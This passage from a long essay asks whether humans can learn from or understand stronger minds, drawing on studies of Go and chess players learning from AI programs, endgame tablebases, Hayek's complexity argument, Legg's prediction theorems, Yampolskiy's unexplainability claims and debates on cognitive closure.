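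An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so other good moves counted as mistakes. The grandmasters were never shown ideas that the pupil program couldn't learn. The study therefore gives good reason to think that some of a stronger mind's ideas can be taught, but it doesn't show what share. The 97.6% doesn't measure the unteachable share either, because many of those candidates were familiar or useless.

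These pupils were also about as close to AlphaZero in chess skill as people get. Schut and colleagues chose them drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can't yet do alone but can do with help. A beginner shown the same lines would probably learn only that AlphaZero often gives up its queen.

### What Go professionals learned

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) rated 5.8 million decisions that professionals made in the first sixty moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move he chose and after the program's best move. If these were 57% and 60%, the decision scored 97 out of 100.

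The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available to everyone the next year. The gain was only about 0.6 points for most moves, but each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so the gains add up. The gain was larger, about 1.1 points, for the first move that made a game different from every earlier game in the records.

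Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

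These tests make pure memorising very unlikely, but they don't show that players learned principles. Someone who has seen thousands of a program's moves may play a similar move in a similar position and do well without knowing why, much as chess masters rely on familiar groups of pieces. A move memorised from another program would also count as the player's own if it differed from KataGo's.

Professionals copied a great deal. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in each corner of the board, where players have traditionally followed standard sequences. The most popular sequence after 2017 had hardly ever appeared before then, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from between 8% and 13% to as much as 37%.

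The best players changed most. By 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that programs supply moves without explanations, and that only the strongest players can work out why the moves are good and how to follow them up. That's plausible, but the strongest players may instead memorise more. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (2025), the same researchers found that players improved most in the early part of the game, which is also the easiest part to memorise.

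### Whether seeing the reasoning helped

AlphaGo's games were public from 2016, but players could see only its moves. Later programs also showed the lines they had calculated and their estimates of who was ahead. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves and found that professionals began to learn only when they could see this reasoning. In a follow-up analysis, only players with access to such programs improved.

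The essayist Henrik Karlsson suspects that the number of examples mattered, rather than the display of reasoning. With a program at home, a player can look at a huge number of good moves and absorb their patterns, as a child absorbs a language. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same programs provided both the reasoning and the examples. An experiment could compare them by giving one group of players thousands of best moves alone, and another group a few hundred moves with the lines behind them.

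Even then, a line of play isn't a reason in Alison Hills's sense. It shows what happens next, but the player still has to work out which features of the position made it happen. Lee Chang-ho, one of the greatest players before the age of programs, urges players to ask what led to a program's move instead of just following it, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026). Many players don't manage this. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes players who train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when the thinking behind them remains mysterious.

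In *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026), the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, says that leading professionals have memorised most of the moves that programs mark as best. He thinks the players who get results are those who digest the moves and make them their own.

His match against KataGo in July 2026 showed both kinds of learning. In the second game, KataGo began one of the long standard sequences that programs have introduced, in which a single mistake can ruin a position. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed it for more than fifty moves without a mistake. At move 102 he had to decide whether to split a large group of KataGo's stones. He had planned to avoid fights and had no memorised sequence to help him, but he attacked and won. In the first game, KataGo had played an early move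 he had never seen, and he lost.

He also started each game two stones ahead. Before the match he said that nobody can now beat such a program on even terms, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The programs beat most professionals even when giving that handicap. Lantz reports that another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of such games. Ten years of study have made professionals better, but the programs are still far ahead.

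### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every possible chess position with a few pieces left, but it doesn't explain why any of those results is right. A computer builds it backwards. It first marks all the checkmates, then the positions where a player can checkmate in one move, then the positions where every move the opponent has allows one of those checkmates. It continues this way until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. To play perfectly, a person only has to look up the position after each possible move.

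In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs used this method on the ending with two bishops against a knight. Chess players had mostly believed since 1851, when Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published their analysis, that the weaker side could draw by placing the knight on a certain kind of square near a corner, with the king beside it. Thompson found that the bishops could drive the knight out. They nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight.

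Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, wanted to know whether a person could turn such a table into knowledge. He and Ivan Bratko asked John Roycroft, a leading authority on chess endings, to try to master the two-bishop ending using the computer's perfect play as a guide. Roycroft studied it for months and divided the win into stages, but he never fully mastered the ending.

Some wins are far longer. In 1991 Lewis Stiller's program found a position in which a rook and knight beat two knights but need 243 moves to force a decisive capture. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position that takes 517 moves to win. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through the 243 moves and compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed to him in Estonian. The pieces seem to wander about for most of the way, and he thought a grandmaster would understand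 the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

Experts can learn from tablebases when the endings are simpler. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn used Thompson's tables to write books on rook endings and endings without pawns that give general advice a good player can use. But the tables contained only the right answers, so he had to find the reasons himself. The 243-move win may have no explanation much shorter than the list of moves, or it may have one that nobody has thought of.

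AlphaZero is a more promising teacher than a tablebase in one respect. A tablebase stores each position separately, so it can give perfect play without containing anything general. AlphaZero has to play well in positions it has never seen, so its network must contain something that carries over between positions, and a pupil might learn that.

### Smaller steps and missing concepts

People can learn to win some endings without matching the tablebase's moves. With a king and rook against a bare king, the tablebase always forces mate in 16 moves or fewer. Chess books teach a slower method. The player uses the rook to shut the enemy king inside a rectangle, makes the rectangle smaller whenever possible, and otherwise brings up his own king to help. A beginner can follow this method without calculating 16 moves ahead. He would often miss the quickest move, and so do badly on a test like the one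 the grandmasters took, but he would win every game.

Matej Guid, Bratko and two colleagues used a computer to help write a similar method for checkmate with a bishop and knight, which can take 33 moves and which many club players fail to carry out. They combined the tablebase with a chess expert's comments to produce an ordered list of goals. Chess teachers who read it thought it would suit their pupils.

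Smaller steps don't help if the pupil lacks a concept that the steps depend on. Suppose White has a king and a pawn against a lone king. The white king stands on the fifth row, directly in front of its pawn, and the black king faces it with one empty square between them. Unless the pawn is at the edge of the board, White wins if it is Black's turn, and Black can draw if it is White's turn. A beginner could confirm this by working through a great many sequences of moves and still not know who was winning when the kings stood somewhere else. Chess players use a concept called the opposition, which means that when the kings face each other like this, whichever has to move must give way. A pupil who understands it can see at once who is winning in many positions he has never studied.

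A human teacher can remember not knowing a concept, such as the opposition in chess, and can guess which step a pupil has missed. Strong programs rarely offer either kind of help. In a comment on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a reader complains that the programs' great strength makes them worse partners than people for reviewing a game.

A bad explanation can also do harm. Michie proposed in 1988 that the strongest kind of machine learning would produce results that people could study to get better at the task. Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested this in 2021 with simple two-player games. People who received a short rule that a program had learned did better than people who taught themselves. But when the rule was too complicated, or took as much mental work as solving the problem directly, people who received it did worse than those who received no explanation.

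If each step has to be small enough for the pupil, some ideas could be out of reach no matter how many steps are taken. Li (2026) proposes in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that any physically limited mind can reach a new idea only through steps below a fixed level of complexity, but this is a postulate without experimental support.

### How to tell a faithful simplification from a satisfying one

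Every explanation for beginners leaves something out, so a pupil can't reject one just because it is incomplete. The pupil needs to know whether the simple version still gives the right answer in the cases where he will use it, and how convincing it feels is a poor guide to this. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular. Adding irrelevant remarks about the brain made the circular ones more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students on a neuroscience course, the people most likely to need an explanation, but not to experts.

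Experts can be fooled too. For over a century, chess players accepted a mistaken account of why a knight could hold out against two bishops. The account was clear and easy to apply, but they could not test it against perfect play until Thompson built his table.

Two explanations from the AlphaZero study differ in how easily they can be tested. Schut and colleagues describe the idea behind the queen sacrifice as, roughly, using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends. This fits so many good moves that it would hardly ever turn out to be wrong. They warn that their descriptions may not capture the ideas fully. The explanation about the black pawn is much better because it predicts that the sacrifice will fail if the pawn is moved back one square, which anyone with a chess program can check.

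A pupil could test his grasp of an explanation in the same way. He could take ten similar positions, change something in each, and write down whether the sacrifice still works before asking the program. If he were guessing yes or no, he would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. He should choose the positions at random, because a teacher might pick ones where a poor rule happens to succeed. An explanation that fails in some positions may still be useful once he knows which ones, just as the points system for pieces is useful to players who know it sometimes misleads.

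A reason that passes such a test is a good one, but AlphaZero may have played the move for a different reason. A program's account of its own thinking could be as unreliable as a person's.

Without a test, students can badly misjudge how much they have learned. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who had only their books. In an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower, but they didn't think they had learned any less. The chatbot often made mistakes, which may explain part of the harm, but many students had just asked it for the answers. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and didn't reveal the answers. Those students did about as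 well in the exam as the students with only books, but believed they had done better.

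## Must a mind be more complex than anything it fully understands?

A pupil may fail to learn from a stronger mind because the steps are too large or because he lacks a concept, and a better teacher might fix either problem. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself, a limit that no teacher could remove. If he is right, nobody can fully explain a mind as complex as their own, let alone a more complex one.

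Hayek held that explaining something means building a mental model of it from parts whose behaviour one already knows. Someone with such a model can say which parts a result depended on and how it would have changed if one of them had been different. Alison Hills's test of understanding is similar.

He distinguished explaining the principle of something from explaining it in detail. Many people know roughly how a clock's mechanism turns its hands at a steady speed, but they can't work out from that how fast a particular clock will run. Physicists know how waves form and travel, but they will probably never predict the shape of one wave at one spot in the ocean. The difference is a matter of degree, because even a detailed explanation leaves something out.

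Hayek's limit applies only to detail. He thought people could understand the principle on which their brains work, and he tried to sketch it in his book. But he denied that people, using those same brains, could ever work out from the principle what a brain would do in particular circumstances.

### Counting features and counting responses

Hayek thought that perceiving and explaining are both ways of sorting things into classes. Suppose a machine sorts objects by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they are round or metal. Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of features, so each object has a complexity of 20. The machine has to respond differently to each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of features, and Hayek takes a number of this kind as the machine's complexity. By these measures, the machine is far more complex than anything it sorts.

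He concluded that a brain would have to be more complex than itself to explain itself fully. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't fully explain itself.

Lewis (2017) traces the argument to an essay Hayek published in 1943. From 1962, Hayek also compared it to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, considers the connection only an analogy or metaphor, so Gödel's proof doesn't support Hayek's conclusion.

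The argument is flawed because Hayek measures the object and the machine in different ways. The machine could have a row of 20 lamps, one for each feature, that light up when an object has those features. Since each lamp is either on or off, the row can show 1,048,576 patterns with only 20 lamps. If we count the lamps as Hayek counts the object's features, the machine scores 20 too.

A machine can also be much simpler than the things it sorts, as when a weighbridge sorts elephants by weight. Hayek would answer that only the features used for sorting count, which here means only the elephant's weight. That saves his premise, but we then can't use it to work out how complex a mind must be to understand an elephant until someone lists the features that matter. *Limits of scientific explanation (II)* likewise stresses that his reasoning rests on very strong assumptions.

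Another of Hayek's examples is a calculator with a nine-digit display. He says it could never work out how many different calculations it can do, because the answer is larger than any number it can show. There are about 250 million billion ways to add two numbers without going over 999,999,999. But that number has only 18 digits, so a user could calculate it in two halves and write each one down.

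A weaker version of his argument does hold. Imagine a mind made of 100 switches, each on or off. A complete record of another such mind's state could take up all 100 switches, leaving none for thinking about the record. But this limits only what a mind can hold at one moment without notes. The argument also assumes that the other mind's switches follow no pattern. If they are all on, for example, "all on" is a complete record, and storing it leaves some switches free.

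Hayek went further and called the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction. Yet a text can give complete instructions for producing itself:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction prints all of it again, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code. Such a program doesn't explain its own behaviour, but it shows that something can contain a full description of itself.

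### The shortest program

To compare a mind with what it studies, we need one measure of complexity for both. A good candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

For example, this line of code in the language Python prints a million digits, 010101 and so on:

print("01"*500000)

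The code is 18 characters long, so the string has very low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, nearly always has a complexity of about a million binary digits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of that length have a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. The first million digits of π look just as random, but a short program can calculate them.

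Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by a limited amount, however complex the object is. A Python program can run on a machine that uses another language if a translator is put in front of it, and the translator's length is the same for every program. A more serious drawback is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to prove something like Hayek's claim. Rao treats an explanation of an AI system as a simpler program that imitates it, and shows that any such program must differ from the system on some input. This is true almost by definition, because a program that always gives the same answers as the system is a program for the system, so it can't be shorter than the shortest one.

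Rao also treats Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of the mental effort needed to understand something, which is much more doubtful. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules and an instruction to try every line of play to the end. A programmer could write it in a few pages, although no computer could finish running it in a practical amount of time. By this measure, a perfect player is almost certainly simpler than the brain of a beginner who could never match it. Similarly, the 243-move win with rook and knight against two knights has a short description, because a short program can build the whole tablebase, but that description doesn't help Krabbé understand the moves.

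A more powerful mind therefore need not be more complex. Even if Hayek's principle were correct, it wouldn't rule out a weaker mind fully explaining a stronger one.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the AI researcher Shane Legg used Kolmogorov complexity to study how complex a predictor must be. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can produce. A predictor sees all the digits so far and guesses the next one. It can use any amount of time and memory, but it must always give an answer. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when that has happened.

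For every predictor, Legg constructs an infinite sequence that it always gets wrong. The first digit is the opposite of the predictor's first guess. Each later digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the digits before it.

A simple predictor might guess whichever digit has come up more often, and guess 0 when there is a tie. We can make it fail every time by choosing each digit to be the opposite of its guess. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. Now 1 is ahead, so it guesses 1 and the second digit is 0. That makes another tie, and the pattern repeats. The sequence is 101010…, which is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would detect the pattern, but the same method would produce a different sequence on which it is always wrong.

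Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help the predictor. The program can write down whichever digit the predictor rates less likely, and the predictor will do essentially no better than a coin toss.

The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess. Suppose the predictor takes 900 binary digits to write down and the instruction to flip its guesses takes 100. The sequence then has a complexity of at most 1,000, so this predictor can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000.

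In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n − c, where c is the fixed amount of complexity that the flipping adds.

This looks like Hayek's principle, but it is weaker because Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. For n = 1,000, a predictor of about 1,021 binary digits, plus a fixed amount of code, can learn every sequence in the class. By Hayek's way of counting, its complexity would depend on how many different sequences it can tell apart, which could be an astronomical number. Measured on the same scale as the sequences, however, the predictor is only slightly more complex than the hardest of them.

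Most of those 1,021 digits store the number of programs of up to 1,000 digits that go on producing output forever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough digits and then follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. No fixed method could work out this number for large enough n, so someone would have to supply it.

### Predictors that nobody can prove are good

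Legg's incompleteness result shows that it can be impossible to prove that a predictor is this powerful. Given any reliable set of axioms, once a level of complexity is high enough, nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, even though infinitely many predictors can.

To see why, suppose n is very large, such as a million, and a program checks every possible proof in order of length. It stops when it finds a proof that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million, and prints that predictor. The program can be short, because it needs only the axioms, code for checking proofs and the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits. But if it printed a predictor, it would be a short program for something that must have a complexity of about a million, which is a contradiction, so the search never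 succeeds. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms, there are no such proofs once n passes somewhere around 1,000.

A beginner might therefore have an extremely powerful predictor and never be able to prove how powerful it is, but a prodigy who relied on the same axioms couldn't prove it either. Both could still judge the predictor by its record on particular sequences.

The flipped sequence also shows that you can understand a process without being able to predict its output. Anyone who has read the construction understands exactly how the sequence is produced, yet a person in the predictor's place would get every digit wrong. A stronger mind with a perfect copy of yours could make your predictions fail in the same way. But AlphaZero chooses moves to win games, not to make your predictions fail, so we can't infer from Legg's theorem how many of its moves you could predict.

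### What simple predictors can learn

Some of Legg's other results are much more encouraging for simple minds. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will get about half of the tosses wrong and then never make another mistake.

That example is somewhat weak because the predictor succeeds only once the complex part is over. A better one repeats the same million tosses forever, so the complex part never ends. A short program that looks for repeated blocks can still learn the sequence from its repetitions and then predict every digit that follows.

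The predictor does this by storing the million digits in its memory. Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg applies it to a predictor, counts only what the predictor starts with, not what it learns later. This matters for the comparison with people, because they also learn things they weren't born knowing. A simple mind can come to know something far more complex than itself by recording it, as long as it has enough memory.

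Legg's most surprising predictor has a small, fixed program. It can learn any sequence produced by a program that reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This limit is generous, allowing more than 10³⁰ steps by the hundredth digit.

After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program up to n digits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards those whose output disagrees with the sequence and bases its guess on the first remaining program in a fixed order. Only finitely many wrong programs come before the first correct one, and each is discarded as soon as a digit contradicts it, so the predictor eventually settles on a program that never fails.

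This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem about complexity. Flipping this predictor's guesses still produces a sequence it fails to predict, but that sequence can't be computed quickly enough to count. The sequences that are hard to predict even with unlimited time are ones no practical computer could produce for long.

This predictor is very slow. After only 100 digits, it may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 10²⁵ times the age of the universe. Limiting the predictor's time brings the difficulty back. Running any time-limited predictor and flipping each guess produces a sequence that it always gets wrong, and the flipping adds almost no time.

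### Following a larger mind step by step

A small machine can work out what a larger one will do if it has the larger one's program. In 1936 Alan Turing imagined a machine that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. He showed how to build a universal machine that can simulate any other machine of this kind. Its tape contains the other machine's table of rules and a record of what that machine is doing. The universal machine looks up the next rule, updates the record and repeats.

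A universal machine can be much simpler than the machines it imitates. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described one with seven internal states and four symbols. With enough tape and time, it could run AlphaZero.

A person with a pencil can also follow a table of rules, so with enough time and paper they could work through any computer program, however large. If the program describes a mind that responds to the world, they would also need a record of everything that mind sees and hears. The physicist David Deutsch uses this ability to work through any program as part of his case that people can explain anything.

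In practice, the limit is severe. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. Someone who carried out one step every second, without sleeping, would complete about as many steps in a lifetime as a laptop does in a second or so. They would also need space to store the paper they used to record the steps.

In theory, limited memory can make a machine easier to predict. A machine with ten switches has 1,024 possible states. If it receives no input and follows fixed rules, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and then it repeats itself. Legg points out that the long-run behavior of such a machine is trivial to predict. But with 300 switches, the cycle could last about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which is too long for any observer to see it repeat.

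Even someone with unlimited time might not understand the mind they were simulating. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle wanted to show that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running a program. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand it, but they generally agreed that the man didn't. Similarly, a person who steps through AlphaZero's calculations will get the right move without knowing what it is for.

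They could find out what would happen without a certain pawn by rerunning the whole calculation, like the beginner who works through every legal move on paper. But they couldn't explain the move in their own words, as Hills's test requires.

Hayek's limit on explanation did not rule out prediction with the help of a machine. He allowed that people who knew the principle of the brain might build one that could predict what a brain would do. He compared it to a calculator, whose users know only that its answers will fit the rules built into it.

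Simulation can also lead to understanding. A researcher with a working copy of a mind can stop it, change one part and see what happens, as often as they like. They might find that many of its steps make no difference, or that thousands of them together do something simple, such as adding two numbers. They could then leave those steps out of the explanation.

### Are people a weaker kind of machine?

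In addition to his argument about predicting superintelligence, Yampolskiy makes a related one about understanding it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) compares people to simple kinds of automata, the abstract machines that computer scientists use to classify problems.

The weakest kind of machine in the comparison, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with five states has to decide whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. There are six possible counts from zero to five opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. If those are two and five, it will give the same answer for "(())" and "((((())", and one of those answers will be wrong.

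An automaton that can also keep a pile of notes, and read only the top one, can match brackets by adding a note for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. But it can't check whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's, because it uses up its notes while counting the b's. A machine that can write anywhere on its input can do both. Turing machines, which have unlimited tape, can recognise languages that none of these can. Yampolskiy thinks people will fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations in the same way that a finite automaton fails to match brackets.

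The mathematics of automata is correct, but it doesn't fit people and AI systems very well. The proof depends on one machine having unlimited memory and the other having a fixed amount. Every real computer has a fixed amount, however large, and a person with a notebook can keep count of brackets as well as a machine can. Yampolskiy concedes that people and superintelligences may belong to the same class if people have infinite time, but he claims that a machine able to hold a trillion items in mind would seem infinite to someone who can hold seven. That may be true, but it supports only a practical limit.

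(Yampolskiy also mentions theoretical machines that could do things no Turing machine can. If such a machine could exist, a person with pencil and paper might be unable to follow it in principle. Nobody has built one or shown that physics allows it.)

The bracket example also counts against the conclusion. The five-state machine fails on a whole class of strings, but a machine with only a few more states can handle every string with up to five opening brackets. And a child who loses count after twenty brackets can still understand what it means for brackets to match, so being unable to work through every case is different from not understanding the rule.

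Yampolskiy also argues, much as Hayek does, that some possible minds have far more states than a human mind, so a person can't have a separate mental state for each of theirs. This is true, but it doesn't follow that a person can't understand such minds. A warehouse with a million light switches has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and anyone can understand it, because each switch works its own lamp.

### What an explanation may leave out

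Yampolskiy counts an explanation as complete only if it is 100% accurate. His example is a neural network that decides on loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank mentions only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also affected the decision. Handing over the whole network would teach the applicant nothing useful.

Part of his case is that some strings of digits can't be shortened without losing information. Most long strings are like this, as the coin tosses showed, but that doesn't mean the bank's decisions are. A network can predict who will repay a loan because there are patterns in how people borrow, whereas a random string has none.

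An explanation may also need to be accurate only for the case it explains. Rao argues that explanations covering a small range of cases can be much simpler than one that covers them all. The bank could tell an applicant that it refused her because her debts were more than half her income, and that it would have approved her if they had been a third. She could test this by asking the bank to run her application again with smaller debts. The explanation might be wrong for a rich pensioner with no salary, but she doesn't need it to cover his case.

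A table that covered every case, with ten bands for each of the hundred facts, would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far too many to write down. A one-line principle can cover a great many of those entries, as long as people accept some exceptions.

Yampolskiy adds that some decisions are impossible to explain. He treats an explanation as a proof, and Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms. But a machine reaches a decision through a finite series of steps, and a record of those steps always shows how the decision arose. It may be impossible to prove that the decision was right, but the machine couldn't prove it from the same axioms either.

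The theorems rule out a predictor that can learn every sequence in a large class while being much simpler than the class allows. They also rule out a short explanation that reproduces a complex system exactly. None of them shows that a beginner can't understand the principles of a particular mind stronger than his own.

AlphaZero's principle takes a few sentences to explain. A network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The program uses these suggestions to look ahead, plays a huge number of games against itself, and adjusts the network to better match the moves the search favored and the results of the games. A beginner who understands this can't predict AlphaZero's next move, but he can predict that it will get stronger with more time to look ahead, and that it is more likely to go wrong in kinds of positions that rarely came up in training. With more study he could learn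 some of the patterns it relies on, and each would let him predict a little more.

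## Are there ideas that no human mind could ever grasp?

A beginner can learn AlphaZero's patterns one at a time only if he can form the concepts they involve. Some philosophers think there are concepts that no human could ever form, however long they studied and however good their teachers were. The British philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he described a type of mind as closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons are real.

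### The argument from other animals

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In his example, a rat can learn to run a complicated maze, but nobody could train it to turn right at every prime number, because rats can't acquire the concept of a prime. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can't match without instruments.

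The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and called it epistemic boundedness. He thought that every mind has some built-in structure, and that any such structure probably makes some thoughts impossible. The argument that these three philosophers share has roughly four steps:

1. For every other animal, there are ideas it can't grasp.
2. The human mind depends on a brain that evolved, as theirs did.
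3. So there are probably limits to what human minds can grasp.
4. Reality doesn't depend on what people can grasp, so some truths probably lie beyond those limits.

Chomsky considers the third step a truism. "Are we some kind of angels?" he asks in a conversation with the linguist Andrea Moro, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*. He also thinks that abilities come with limits. The genes that give a human embryo arms and legs prevent it from growing wings, and he expects the same to be true of thinking.

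People can't grow wings, but they can fly in aeroplanes. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, yet physicists understand it as well as they understand visible light. The philosopher Michael Vlerick, in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014), accepts that biology constrains human minds but denies that this puts any part of the world out of their reach. Anyone arguing from the third step to the fourth has to show that tools and teaching can't overcome these limits.

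Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, supported the fourth step without comparing species. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that we can conceive of things these people can't, and that there might be others as far above us as we are above them. Suppose one of the people Nagel imagined wondered whether there were truths that none of them would ever understand. He would be right, even if no cleverer people existed. This is a good reason to think closure makes sense, but it doesn't show that anyone is actually closed to anything, because Nagel stipulates that the people in his example can't learn more.

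McGinn defines cognitive closure in terms of types of mind, and a human beginner and a human prodigy presumably have the same type. So even if McGinn is right, closure gives us no reason to think that an ordinary mathematician can't follow Ramanujan. Closure matters when we compare people with some other kind of mind.

### Is consciousness closed to us?

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people can never form a concept of that property. If they examine their own experience, they find pains and colours but not how these depend on the brain. If they look at the brain, they find only things with shapes and positions, and McGinn thinks no arrangement of such things could make it clear why anyone feels pain.

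He also denies that scientists could infer the missing property from what they see. They could infer that molecules exist because molecules are like visible objects, only smaller. But they can explain a brain's physical behaviour using further physical properties alone, so they never have a reason to introduce the one that explains consciousness.

A bigger brain wouldn't help if it still formed concepts in the same ways. The missing theory might even be simple. In the London Review of Books essay *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, Fodor describes McGinn's view that people may be "smart in the wrong way".

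McGinn's argument has a gap. He considers the two sources of evidence separately, but scientists can use them together. A volunteer can report what she is experiencing while a scanner records what is happening in her brain. The data then include her experience, and a purely physical theory would leave some of the data unexplained. So scientists have a reason to look for a property that connects experience to the brain, although they may never find it.

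McGinn could answer that even a theory that fitted all these data would baffle us. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think he confuses being unable to find the true theory with finding it but never grasping it intuitively. McGinn's remark that the head spins at the thought of matter producing consciousness is evidence only that the true theory would be hard to grasp intuitively.

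Their example is quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this natural, but physicists can still use the equations to predict what particles do. The distinction is sound, though physicists may grasp more of quantum mechanics than the example suggests. They can predict without calculating that covering one of two slits will make the fine stripes on the screen behind the slits disappear. By de Regt's standard, the theory is intelligible to them, even if they can't picture what the particle is doing.

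Vlerick and Boudry admit in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails. There may still be truths that people can't reach.

### Does being able to ask the question help?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that other animals can't understand the questions they are unable to answer. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, reports Dennett's example of a dog, which will never find out whether there is a largest prime number and will never wonder about it either. People, however, can ask how the brain produces consciousness, discuss the question and improve it. Boudry doubts that there are questions people can understand perfectly well but will never be able to answer.

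McGinn had already imagined a mind in that position, one that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules. Children are often in the same position for a while. A nine-year-old can understand the question of whether four colours are enough for every map, but the proof would mean nothing to her.

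Dennett's objection also doesn't apply to ideas so foreign to us that we can't ask about them. Rats aren't baffled by prime numbers, because they don't know there is anything to understand. If people are closed to some ideas in the same way, they won't have noticed. Boudry accepts that there may be such "unknown unknowns", but points out that nobody can say anything about them.

Dennett's other argument started from Chomsky's own teaching that people can understand an endless variety of new sentences. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett asked readers to think of every possible book. One of these books must contain the best explanation of free will that anyone could give in short, grammatical English sentences. If people can understand each sentence, it is hard to see why they couldn't understand the book.

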